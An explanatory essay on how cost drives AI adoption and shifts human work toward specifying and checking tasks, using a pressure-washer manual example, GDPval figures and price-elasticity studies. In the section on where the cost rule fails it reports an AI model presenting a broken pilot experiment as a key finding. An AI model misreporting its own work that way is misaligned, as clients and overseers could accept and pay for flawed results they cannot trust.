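# How the cost of AI tools drives their adoption and changes the work of specifying tasks

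## What does the argument say?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Economists mostly explain it by cost. A firm installs a loom, a cash machine or a piece of software when the machine is the cheaper way to do the work. Generative AI only partly fits this explanation. The tools cost little to run and cover a huge range of office work, but their output doesn't always match what a skilled person would have produced, and people have to describe what they want. The economics therefore also depend on how good the result has to be and how much description it takes.

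The argument is that buyers adopt a machine when it is the cheapest way to get an adequate result, and that people then spend more of their effort specifying what they want from machines. An *adequate result* is one the buyer would accept and use, even if a skilled person would have done better. *Specification* is everything that tells the person or machine doing the work what the buyer wants, including examples, tests, reference files and standard formats as well as written instructions.

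No single author has set out the whole chain. The first step comes from the economics of automation, and the second draws on contract theory, the history of technology and recent studies of AI use. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, comes closest to stating the end point outright, with the prediction that "most tasks in the future will be about specification & AI control". Getting there takes four premises:

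1. Buyers compare the full cost of accepted results, whoever or whatever produces them.
2. An imperfect machine can win that comparison.
3. A machine does not share the unstated knowledge that a human worker brings.
4. Someone must therefore supply that knowledge.

The conclusion is that human effort moves toward specification.

A hypothetical firm wants to sell its pressure washers in Germany, but their sixty-page user manual is in English. It can pay a freelance translator or have an AI model translate the manual.

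### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Premise 1 rests on economists' task-based view of automation, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first model of this kind to Champernowne in 1961. In their own version, a worker produces one unit of a task's output for a wage *w*, and a machine produces the same unit with *k* units of capital, each costing *R* in interest and depreciation. The firm uses the machine only if *R* × *k* is no more than *w*, so wages must be high enough to make an invented machine worth buying. Zeira's earlier *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) used this reasoning to show that labour-saving inventions spread only in countries with high productivity.

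In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their model is driven by the falling price of computing. In US data for 1960 to 1998, they found that labour shifted out of routine tasks from the 1970s on, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. Acemoglu and Restrepo later added an offsetting effect, in which machines displace people from old tasks but new tasks appear where people have the advantage. If the argument is right, writing specifications is one of those new tasks.

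In Zeira's model, a machine's unit of output is identical to a worker's. AI output often isn't, so a version for AI has to count only the results that buyers accept. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) does this with a model in which a firm gives a task to AI exactly when the whole cost of acceptable output, including retries, human review and expected correction, is no more than the cost of human production. The formula has no separate term for writing the instructions, so the *full cost of an accepted result* adds one. This full cost is the cost of running the machine plus the cost of specifying, checking, and repairing or redoing the work.

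For the manual, suppose the translator charges €3,000 for sixty hours. The firm's own staff, at €50 an hour, spend two hours on the brief and two hours checking the translation, which brings the total to €3,200. The AI model costs €5 to run, but staff also spend six hours preparing a glossary and instructions, twelve hours checking the German, and eight hours repairing the pages that fail, which brings the total to €1,305. Using the AI model therefore costs less than half as much as hiring the translator, but about 260 times the €5 it takes to run the model.

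*How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the standard argument that firms use whichever mix of machines and people they *believe* is cheapest, and that competitors undercut those that guess wrong. This allows for a good deal of error in the short run.

A deeper objection is that firms may buy bundles of tasks rather than individual tasks. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that many jobs survive for this reason. Nakamura and Zeira concede that treating a task and a job as the same thing is a simplification. A taxi driver drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares, and loses the job when the car drives itself, even though the driver could still do the rest. Radiologists, by contrast, have kept their jobs so far. Narayanan contrasts Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists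 with projections that the profession will grow for decades, and suggests that "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks". Autor (2026), who helped build the task view, lists whether it is sufficient for AI among the field's big questions in *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides. The translator might notice that a safety warning is ambiguous in the *English* and telephone the engineer, even though nobody had listed that as a task or would notice if it were left off the invoice.

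### Good enough

Premise 2 depends on buyers having an *adequacy bar*, the lowest quality they accept for a given task. If a buyer accepted only the best available German, they would never choose a worse machine, however low its price. A machine's *acceptance rate* is the share of its results that meet the bar. If forty-five of the sixty pages are usable without changes, the rate is 75 per cent.

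The idea that people choose by a threshold goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that real buyers can't know every option and its consequences and pick the best, as a perfectly rational buyer would. Instead, they form an idea of how good an option they ought to find, search, and take the first one that meets it, which Simon called satisficing. In the argument about AI, buyers also use a threshold, but they pick the *cheapest* adequate option rather than the first. The difference may be small in practice, since Simon allowed that satisficing might amount to optimal choice in the long run, once the cost of searching is counted.

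The programmer Richard Gabriel made a version of this argument about computing in *The Rise of Worse is Better*, to explain why the Unix operating system and the C language had spread when more carefully designed rivals had not. (A rebuttal signed by Nickieben Bourbaki, *Worse is Better is Worse*, dates the slogan to spring 1989 and its publication to June 1991.) Gabriel argued that Unix and C spread everywhere because they were simple, ran on weak machines, and gave people perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of what they wanted. Once they had spread, there was pressure to improve them. People who cite the slogan tend to leave out Gabriel's condition that the simple product must be basically good to begin with. He thought C failed that condition as a language for AI software.

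One of Gabriel's stories illustrates the second half of the argument. When something interrupted a long operation, the elegant design would back out and resume by itself. Unix was simpler because it left more of the work to its users. It sometimes just returned an error code, and the programmer had to write a check and try again.

Simon and Gabriel disagree about how the standard for acceptable work will change. In Simon's account, aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful, while Gabriel expected users of the cheap product to learn to expect less. With manuals, fluent machine-translated German might make customers impatient with clumsy German, or everyone might get used to slightly flat prose. Premise 2 requires only that the standard is below the best a person can do, for enough tasks to matter.

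A machine can also meet the standard without copying the person. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, although they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation. Nor does a machine have to do the whole task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that *partial automation*, in which a machine does part of a task and people do the rest, is often the cheapest arrangement. Good accuracy is fairly cheap to reach, they reason, but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so a firm saves money by settling for less and having people handle the remainder. The firm with the pressure washers does this when its staff rewrite fifteen pages by hand.

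### What the translator knew

Suppose the translator has worked for the firm before and knows that the German dealer has its own name for the spray lance, that the part numbers must match the sticker on the box, and that the firm once had trouble over a vague warning about hot water. None of this is in the English file, and nobody put it in the brief, because the translator already knew it.

Premise 3 concerns the local facts and preferences that a worker picks up by being around. An AI model may well surpass the translator in German and in general knowledge of pressure washers, but it lacks these local details unless the buyer supplies them. Leaving them out causes *underspecification*, meaning that the instruction lacks requirements that matter, so several different results fit it. For example, a translation that calls the lance by three different names is a correct response to "translate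 this into German".

Earlier machines made the point more brutally, since they brought no knowledge at all. Autor and colleagues describe the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards; one surviving portrait of Jacquard took more than 10,000 of them. They also quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell", to explain why so many ordinary tasks resisted programming. People do these things without being able to state the rules. A human employee spares the employer much of the telling. In Simon's example, an employer hires a secretary without knowing which letters will need typing, and decides later. (Why it costs so much to say everything in advance is a subject for contract theory.)

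Premise 4 follows if the missing knowledge matters to the result and the machine cannot get it any other way. In the example, someone at the firm has to write down the dealer's term for the lance. People can reduce this work through *task redesign*, which means changing the task, its materials or its surroundings so that a limited machine can do it. Autor and colleagues note Simon's observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. The firm could replace half its safety text with standard pictograms so that there is less to translate. But someone has to do the redesign, and a standard format is itself a kind of specification.

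There is some evidence that people behave as premises 3 and 4 predict. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two briefs for the same long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI *agent*, which carries out a task in many steps with little human input. The briefs for colleagues gave the goal and room to explore, like a "compass", while the AI briefs were more prescriptive, like "railway tracks". One participant's AI brief contained everything in the human one plus orders about daily check-ins, tone and never making assumptions. The participants never ran the briefs, so the study records only what experienced users think an AI needs, and they may be wrong or out of date.

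The same researchers also describe translation as a small, well-defined job that needs only a short prompt. That is fair for a paragraph, but for a manual it depends on how many lances and stickers there are.

Specification has a narrower meaning in AI safety research, where it refers to the problem of building systems that do what people intended. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. The manual is a milder example of the same difference between what people ask for and what they want.

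### Specifying, checking and counting the hours

*Verification* is checking whether a result is what the buyer wanted. It is distinct from specification, though the two are easily confused because both require knowing what one wants. The sales manager may recognise a clear German warning without being able to write down what makes it clear. A complete glossary takes an afternoon to write, but checking that sixty pages follow it takes much longer. The two sometimes overlap, as when a reviewer who corrects the name of the lance adds something the brief left out. A test also serves both purposes, since someone writes it as part of the specification and later runs it to verify the result.

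*Specification effort* is the human time and thought that go into producing a specification, measured per task or in total. In the example, the firm's specification effort on one manual rises from two hours with the translator to six with the machine. Its share of all human hours on the manual rises from 3 per cent to 23 per cent, because the translator's sixty hours are no longer needed. The conclusion is true on these made-up figures, but the main change is that checking and repair go from two hours to twenty.

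A better model might need only one hour of instruction per manual instead of six. If translation also becomes so cheap that the firm translates twenty manuals it would never have paid a person to translate, it will spend twenty hours on instructions where it used to spend six. The claims that better AI needs less specification and that people spend more time specifying could therefore both be true of this firm.

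### Where the disagreement lies

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe logically, but people dispute how often real firms behave that way. Premises 3 and 4 face more direct challenges, as does the step to the conclusion.

One objection to premise 3 is that a capable agent may be able to find what the buyer left unsaid. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested this on five programming tasks by cutting the specification down to a bare user story, a short statement of what the user needs. Running cost rose by about 30 per cent on average, and by 13 to 115 per cent depending on the task. The share of attempts that solved the task fell by only 1.9 percentage points, and the data are compatible with no fall or with one of about seven points. A natural reading is that the agent worked out much of the missing detail, and the buyer spent more on computing instead of writing that detail down. But five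 tasks are very few, and code is a favourable setting because so much of the context is in the files, whereas the dealer's name for the lance might not be in any file.

The dispute over premise 4 is about who supplies the knowledge. Agents can draft specifications and ask questions about them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviews early evidence from software that AI moves people from writing specifications to reviewing them, while intent and domain knowledge still come from people. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) similarly argues that agents are well suited to spotting ambiguity and drafting, but that a responsible person has to commit to what the words mean. It also offers the hypothesis that, beyond some point, making a task's specification more rigorous isn't worth the extra effort, which would limit the specification effort per task. A forum post, *Don't write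 off human labor yet*, argues more confidently that a human role will last, because someone must always decide what to make, and predicts that such work will earn a wage premium. However, deciding can be quick. If a person approves a machine-drafted brief in two minutes, that satisfies premise 4 but gives the conclusion little support.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the strongest challenge to the conclusion itself. It says that older automation required people to codify the task thoroughly. With agents, a firm can safely automate a task if the agent costs less than the wage and a person can check the output at an acceptable cost, even if a full specification would be impossibly expensive. The paper's examples are protein folding and mathematical proof, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine reached it. Human effort would then shift mainly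 to verification. The firm would write a one-line request and pay a German proofreader to check the result, but the proofreader would still need to ask someone what the dealer calls the lance.

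## When does a cheaper but worse machine win?

The firm with the pressure washers compared two bills after the fact. A buyer who has to choose beforehand doesn't know whether the machine's result will be usable, so the sum has to allow for the chance that it won't be. Suppose the buyer writes a specification, runs the machine once, reviews the result, and pays a person to do the whole task if the result falls below the adequacy bar. On average, the machine is then the cheaper choice if

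*S* + *M* + *R* + (1 − *a*) × *H* < *H*

where *H* is the cost of having a person do the task, *S*, *M* and *R* are the costs of specifying the work, running the machine and reviewing the result, and *a* is the acceptance rate.

The buyer pays *S*, *M* and *R* every time and avoids paying *H* in a share *a* of cases, so the rule simplifies to *S* + *M* + *R* < *a* × *H*. The machine is therefore worth using only if the acceptance rate *a* is above (*S* + *M* + *R*) ÷ *H*. The buyer can spend up to *a* × *H* − *M* − *R* on specification before the person becomes cheaper, and dividing that amount by an hourly wage gives the break-even specification time.

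The rule makes two simplifications that matter in practice. A person also needs a brief, and somebody usually checks the person's work, so *S* and *R* should include only what the buyer spends beyond the cost of briefing and checking a person. The rule also treats a failed result as worthless, though repairing one can cost less than redoing it. The translator would have charged €750 to redo the manual's fifteen bad pages, but the firm's own staff repaired them for €400.

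### A task worth $361

OpenAI has published figures that fit this rule well. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on office work from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI versions. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, taking over an hour on average. Grok's work was occasionally identifiable because it mentioned Grok by name.

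The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6 per cent of tasks. Running costs were available only for OpenAI's models, the best of which, GPT-5, matched or beat the expert on 39 per cent. An expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, which costs $361 at median US wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. Running GPT-5 cost about $0.76, or 1/474 as much as the expert.

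The ratio of 474 applies only if the buyer uses whatever comes out. If an expert reviews the result and redoes the task whenever GPT-5 loses, the expected cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

and the machine is only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert.

That saving comes from the paper's formula, which has no term for specification because the professionals had already written the requests. The $54 difference between $361 and $307 pays for about 60 minutes of specification at the experts' average wage. If writing the instructions takes longer than that, hiring the expert is cheaper. This figure and the other specification times below are calculated from the paper's averages and were not published by Patwardhan and colleagues. They assume that the person writing the specification earns as much as the expert. Doing the calculation in minutes instead of dollars gives a limit of 44 minutes,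 because a review takes 27 per cent as long as the task but costs only 24 per cent as much.

The averages probably overstate the saving. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer, so the ones an expert has to redo are dearer than average. (Elsewhere the paper puts the average task at 9.49 hours and $398. Those values would make the saving 1.21 times, so the discrepancy hardly matters.)

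When review costs $86, a model has to succeed about 24 per cent of the time to be worth trying, even if specification costs nothing. GPT-4o, an older model, cost about seven cents a task, 5,172 times less than the expert, but it won only 12.5 per cent of the time, which brings its full cost to about $402. It was the cheapest to run of the four OpenAI models in the cost analysis, and the only one whose full cost exceeded the cost of hiring the expert.

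Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the expected cost if the expert keeps asking for new attempts instead of stepping in after the first failure. It approaches (*M* + *R*) ÷ *a*, and GPT-5's saving rises to 1.63 times. For GPT-4o, retrying raises the expected cost, because each attempt costs $86 to review and has a one-in-eight chance of success. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The researchers think this understates the savings, since a real expert would improve the prompt between attempts and get quicker at reviewing. But it may also overstate them. If a translation fails because nobody told the model the dealer's name for the spray lance, a second attempt with the same prompt will probably fail for the same reason.

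### Usable instead of better

GDPval sets a high bar, since a buyer may still happily use a result that loses to the work of a professional with 14 years' experience. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to hand decisions to AI agents even when the decisions are no better or somewhat worse, as long as the cost and effort fall dramatically.

To test how much the quality bar matters, the GDPval researchers took a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human expert and asked other experts how serious the failures were. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with "catastrophic" making up about 3 per cent of all ratings. In 23 per cent of cases, the new graders preferred the model's version. The rest, a little under half, were acceptable but worse than the expert's.

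A buyer who wants only a usable result would reject just the bad and catastrophic ones. GPT-5 failed 61 per cent of the time, and 29 per cent of those failures were bad or catastrophic, so this buyer would reject about 18 per cent of results. The acceptance rate rises from 39 to about 82 per cent, and the expected cost falls to about $151. The buyer can spend about 235 minutes on specification before the expert becomes the cheaper choice. With the same model at the same price, the saving rises from 15 to 58 per cent of the human cost.

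This calculation assumes that the sample represents all of GPT-5's failures, that checking for usability takes as long as comparing two versions, and that the buyer and the graders agree on what is usable. It also assumes that every win was usable. But graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time and nobody reviewed the wins a second time, so some of them might have been bad as well.

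### Newer models and the cost of checking

By April 2026 the scores had more than doubled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 84.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 80.3 per cent, counting ties as successes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that graders can award a win, a tie or a loss, and that the public leaderboard has one score for wins and another for wins plus ties. The 39 per cent for GPT-5 seems to include ties too. The cost analysis defines it as wins, but CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8 per cent of tasks. The old and new figures are therefore roughly comparable.

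OpenAI has since reported less on this measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives an Elo rating on a related test, but the rating ranks models against one another and can't be used in the rule. In October, EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

The table shows the calculation for GPT-5.5, with the same human, review and running costs as for GPT-5. A tenfold rise in running cost would add only about $7.

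| Case | Acceptance rate | Expected cost | Times cheaper than the expert | Affordable specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, must match the expert | 12.5% | $402 | 0.9 | none |
| GPT-5, must match the expert | 39% | $307 | 1.18 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5, must be usable | 82% | $151 | 2.4 | 235 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, must match the expert | 84.9% | $141 | 2.6 | 246 minutes |
| A perfect model | 100% | $87 | 4.2 | 307 minutes |

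Accepting usable work from GPT-5, instead of holding it to a higher standard, saves almost as much as keeping the higher standard and switching to GPT-5.5. A buyer who accepted usable work in 2025 therefore already saved almost as much as a buyer with the higher standard would in 2026.

Even a perfect model would be only about 4.2 times cheaper than the expert, because the buyer would still spend $86 reviewing each result. Review makes up 28 per cent of the expected cost with GPT-5 and 61 per cent with GPT-5.5. The formula in Esposito and Zhang limits the savings in the same way. If review and correction take *v* hours for every hour the task would take a person, the full cost can't fall below *v* times the human cost, however cheap computing becomes. In GDPval, review alone makes *v* about 0.27, or 0.24 if measured in dollars instead of hours.

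Buyers can raise the ceiling on savings by checking less. Reviewing only one result in five from a perfect model would cut costs by a factor of about 20. But the buyer can't know that the model is perfect without checking, and with an imperfect model the same policy would let four-fifths of the faulty results through. The ceiling is also somewhat too low because the paper omits the time spent reviewing the expert's work. If the buyer would have checked that work just as thoroughly, the ceiling is a factor of about 5.2.

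### What an hour of specification has to achieve

The rule has separate terms for specification and acceptance, but specification affects the acceptance rate. An hour is 15 per cent of a 404-minute task, so an extra hour spent specifying a single task of that length has to raise the acceptance rate by at least 15 percentage points to save as much time as it takes. If the resulting specification serves fifty similar tasks, a rise of 0.3 of a point is enough. A glossary shared across many tasks can therefore be worth writing when a long, careful prompt for a single job is not.

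Many of GPT-5's failures in GDPval were obvious formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a general, reusable prompt telling it to use standard fonts, convert its slides into images and check them before handing in the work. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. On a $361 task, that increase is worth about $18, or 20 minutes of the expert's time, each time someone uses the prompt.

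GDPval's acceptance rates also depend on a lot of specification work that the cost analysis leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders considered 89 per cent of the tasks well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to less than half their length. The tasks also exclude work that relies on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. The 84.9 per cent acceptance rate therefore applies to office work that somebody has already specified well.

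Results are much less encouraging when nobody has prepared the work for the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models Epoch's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held the results to the standard they would apply to an employee. The models had to gather context and use tools themselves. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the standard.

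Even with an acceptance rate of zero, the machine can do more here than add the cost of review, because a colleague can repair a result that is two-thirds right, and repair may be much quicker than starting again. The sample also excludes the clearest success, which is making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one in one try, so Epoch took that task out of the evaluation and now partly automates it. Using the same models, Epoch therefore has one task that passes the rule and many that probably don't, which is a good reason to distrust any single acceptance rate for "AI".

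### Why the machine often gets only part of the task

In the calculations so far, the machine attempts the whole task. Li and colleagues instead let the firm choose how accurate a system to build. Under scaling laws, a model's performance improves predictably with more data, computing and size, but each addition improves it by less, so near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. Each further improvement also saves less, because less human work is left to remove.

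An invented example shows how the two curves meet. A warehouse pays people $100,000 a year to flag damaged parcels in photographs. A model that costs $1,000 to train leaves 20 per cent of this work to people, and every tenfold increase in training spending halves that share.

| Spending on the model | Work left to people | Total cost for one warehouse | Total cost for 100 warehouses sharing a model |
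|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | $21,000 | $2,001,000 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $1,010,000 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $105,000 | $600,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 2.5% | $1,002,500 | $1,250,000 |

A single warehouse should spend $10,000 on a model and leave people a tenth of the work, while a hundred warehouses that share a model should spend $100,000 and leave people a twentieth. The larger scale justifies a better model, but automating the last few per cent of the work isn't worth the money in either case.

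Li and colleagues fitted their model to computer vision, software that interprets images, using 420 tasks from 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurate the software must be for each task. They then estimated how much labour a given accuracy saves from how much uncertainty the software leaves for a person to resolve, since people take longer over more uncertain decisions. If each firm deploys its own system, it is worth automating tasks or parts of tasks that account for about 11 per cent of the pay for vision-related work. Most of that saving comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply if a supplier spreads the development cost over every firm with the same task, and the firms that adopt the system then typically automate most of the task.

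The 11 per cent figure applies only to one kind of AI and to firms that bear much of the development cost themselves. A firm that pays GPT-5's 76 cents a task shares the development cost with millions of others, and someone else has decided how much accuracy to pay for. High training costs affect that firm mainly by influencing which tasks suppliers choose to perfect. The time its staff have for supervision is more likely to limit how much it uses AI.

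In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) build a theory around that limit. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between working and supervising an AI tool, which produces tasks in a fixed mix. The tool is useful only if an hour of supervising it produces more than the worker could produce alone in an hour in the same mix. A tool that meets this condition may still not help, because the mix may not be what the job is short of. For example, a lawyer who is short of time with clients gains little from a tool that is very good at another part of the job.

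It is best to use the tool for part of the work when it is capable enough to be worth using, but not capable enough to be worth using all the time. If the tool drafts contracts, the first few drafts free up the lawyer's time for clients, but a fiftieth draft is no use without a client who needs it. The model also predicts that a small improvement near the first threshold, where the tool becomes worth using at all, can greatly increase adoption. This fits the GDPval calculations, in which an AI model with a 20 per cent acceptance rate is worth nothing to the buyer and one with a 30 per cent rate is worth using on the average task.

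### So-so automation

A machine that saves its buyer only a few dollars can still put a person out of work. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation. The usual examples are self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus. "So-so" refers to the small saving rather than the quality of the result, though the result is often mediocre too.

Automation displaces people from old tasks and creates new ones, but it also has a productivity effect. When a machine makes something much cheaper, buyers can spend the savings on more of it or on other things, and some of that money pays for human work. Suppose a machine does a $361 task for $340, with no human help. The worker loses $361 in pay and the buyer saves $21. If the machine does it for $20, the worker still loses $361, but the buyer has $341 to spend elsewhere. So-so automation, like the $340 machine, displaces as many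 people as a better machine would but creates less demand for their work.

GPT-5 reduces the cost of a task by a factor of only 1.18, but it also displaces little human work. Nearly all of the remaining $307 is human pay for reviewing results and redoing failures, so the machine removes only about $54 worth of human work per task. The person who reviews the work may not be the person who used to do it, so the latter may still lose work. Large displacement with a small gain is more likely when the machine is expensive, or when the buyer passes the human work to someone else. A shop with self-checkout tills no longer pays a cashier to scan the shopping, but customers now do the scanning unpaid, and their time doesn't appear in the shop's accounts.

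### Where the rule fails

Self-checkout shows that following the rule can benefit the buyer but leave people as a whole worse off. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar case in the job market, where AI has greatly reduced the effort of applying. Each applicant has good reason to send more applications, and many firms now report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Somebody has to read them or buy another machine to do it. In the pressure washer example, a customer who misreads a poor German warning about hot water may get scalded. The firm takes that injury into account only if a court makes it pay or other customers hear about it.

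Buyers may also miss faults in the work. The rule counts a result as adequate when the reviewer accepts it, so a missed fault raises the acceptance rate and makes the machine look cheaper. During the Epoch tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues noticed the problem, but a client with no background in research might well have accepted the report and paid for it.

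Hidden faults can lower quality across a whole market, as George Akerlof showed for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars stop selling, which lowers the average further. A translator faces a similar problem if the sales manager can't tell excellent German from passable German and so has no reason to pay more for it. The cheap machine may then win even though a properly informed manager would have preferred the translator. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for information about how well agents perform, through benchmarks and word of mouth, and think some agents will become known for particular uses. They also expect people to accept imperfect agents but to want to know where those agents are likely to fail.

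Rare catastrophic failures can also cancel the savings from a cheaper machine. In GDPval, these are failures such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation of fraud or advice that would cause physical harm. They made up 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures and about 1.8 per cent of everything it produced, or one in 55. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves out the damage. If reviewers missed every one of these errors, an average loss of about $3,000 per catastrophic failure would cancel the $54 saving on each task. For the buyer who wants only usable work and saves $210 per task, the loss would have to average about $11,500. If reviewers caught nine in ten, both figures would be ten times as high.

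An insulted customer may cost less than that, but a missed cancer costs far more. The same acceptance rate can therefore justify using the machine in a marketing department, while in a hospital it can rule the machine out or at least justify a much more expensive review. Experts make catastrophic mistakes too, so only the machine's *extra* disasters should count against it. GDPval doesn't report how often experts make such mistakes, so we can't tell how many of the machine's are extra.

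Some buyers want more than an adequate result. Economists call products vertically differentiated when buyers agree on which is better but differ in how much more they would pay for it. The rule ignores this difference because it counts both brilliant and barely adequate results as accepted. Having an expert redo a usable but mediocre result costs $361, so the buyer should do that only if the better version is worth at least $361 more. It might be worth that much for a pitch to a large client, but probably not for the minutes of a meeting. Even a buyer who wants expert quality every time can save money by trying GPT-5 first and redoing everything that falls short of the expert. This costs $307 on average instead of $361, provided that the reviewer can tell the difference and the instructions take less than an hour.

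AI suppliers sell to both sorts of buyer by offering several grades of machine. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, priced at $30, $15 and $6 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). The grades overlap and change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous top model, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, a smart but expensive model, is already not worth its price for many tasks.

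Whether a more expensive model is worth using depends on the value of the task. Its extra running cost must be less than the increase in acceptance rate multiplied by the cost of having a human do the task. On a $361 task, one percentage point of acceptance is worth $3.61, so a model that costs $3 more and raises the acceptance rate by one point is worth using. On a $5 task, the same improvement is worth five cents, which doesn't cover the extra $3.

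## Do firms buy the cheapest AI that is good enough?

Buyers who follow the cost rule should stop paying for a better model once its extra successes are worth less than its extra price. Businesses in 2025 did not appear to do this. They used AI most for tasks that were expensive to run, and they mostly ignored open models that scored nearly as well as the leading ones and cost much less. Then in 2026 several large companies overspent on AI, capped their staff's use of it and started moving work to cheaper models.

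In 2025 the price of running a model was a tiny part of the full cost of most tasks, but by 2026 it had become a large part for the heaviest users. Buyers therefore didn't necessarily change their minds between the two years.

### Expensive tasks and heavy use

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examines how businesses use Anthropic's Claude models. It draws on a sample of a million records from August 2025, all from customers whose own software sends requests to Claude and who pay by the token. The researchers matched each record to a task in a US catalogue of occupations, then compared the average cost of tasks with how often they came up. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks, yet they made up 44 per cent of the traffic. Across broad occupational groups, a 1 per cent higher cost went with 3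 per cent more use.

No prices rose in these data, so this pattern doesn't show that firms buy more AI when the price goes up. Tasks here are expensive mainly because they take a lot of text. Programming is expensive because the model has to read a lot of code, and it is common because models are good at it and software firms adopt new tools early. Isolating the effect of price on demand would require changing the price of a task while keeping its usefulness the same.

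The researchers' counting method may also inflate the correlation. Each record is one request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A programming agent can send dozens of requests for a single job, many containing a lot of code, so one job may raise both measured cost and measured use.

Appel and colleagues then compared more similar tasks by controlling for occupational group and how Claude chatbot users divide the same task between themselves and the model. A 1 per cent higher cost was now associated with 0.29 per cent less use, so a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by about 3 per cent. They call this a preliminary exploration. It still compares different tasks, and everyone in the sample had already chosen Claude, so firms that found it too expensive are missing. They note that they did not study how customers respond to competitors' prices.

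They conclude that capability and the value of automating a task matter more than cost, and they suspect that getting the right information to the model is often a tighter constraint than either. The cost argument also predicts that token prices will matter little. In the GDPval calculation, running GPT-5 accounted for 76 cents of an expected cost of $307. A 10 per cent discount on tokens would save less than eight cents, too little to change the plans of a buyer who is paying $86 for a review. Weak price sensitivity would count against the argument only if buyers cared just as little about the cost of reviewing and redoing the work.

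### One model at several prices

A better test keeps the model the same and lets the price vary. This is possible with open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Any company with enough computing power can host these models and set its own price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection.

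Economists measure how buyers respond to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of −0.55 when they compared all the open models on the same day. That figure understates the response, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing companies that host the same model gave −1.08. The strictest estimate, which also controlled for lasting differences between hosts and each model's daily popularity, was −1.11. A host that charges 1 per cent more therefore sells about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens.

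This response is surprisingly mild, since a customer who changes host gets the same model. The whole market must respond even less, because switching hosts doesn't reduce the amount of AI a customer buys. Demirer and colleagues infer that a general price cut would not raise total spending in the short run. Their estimates have two weaknesses. OpenRouter's software picks the host for some customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response reflects the software's choices rather than the customers'. The method also measures only day-to-day changes, so it misses a firm that takes six months to build a product around cheap tokens.

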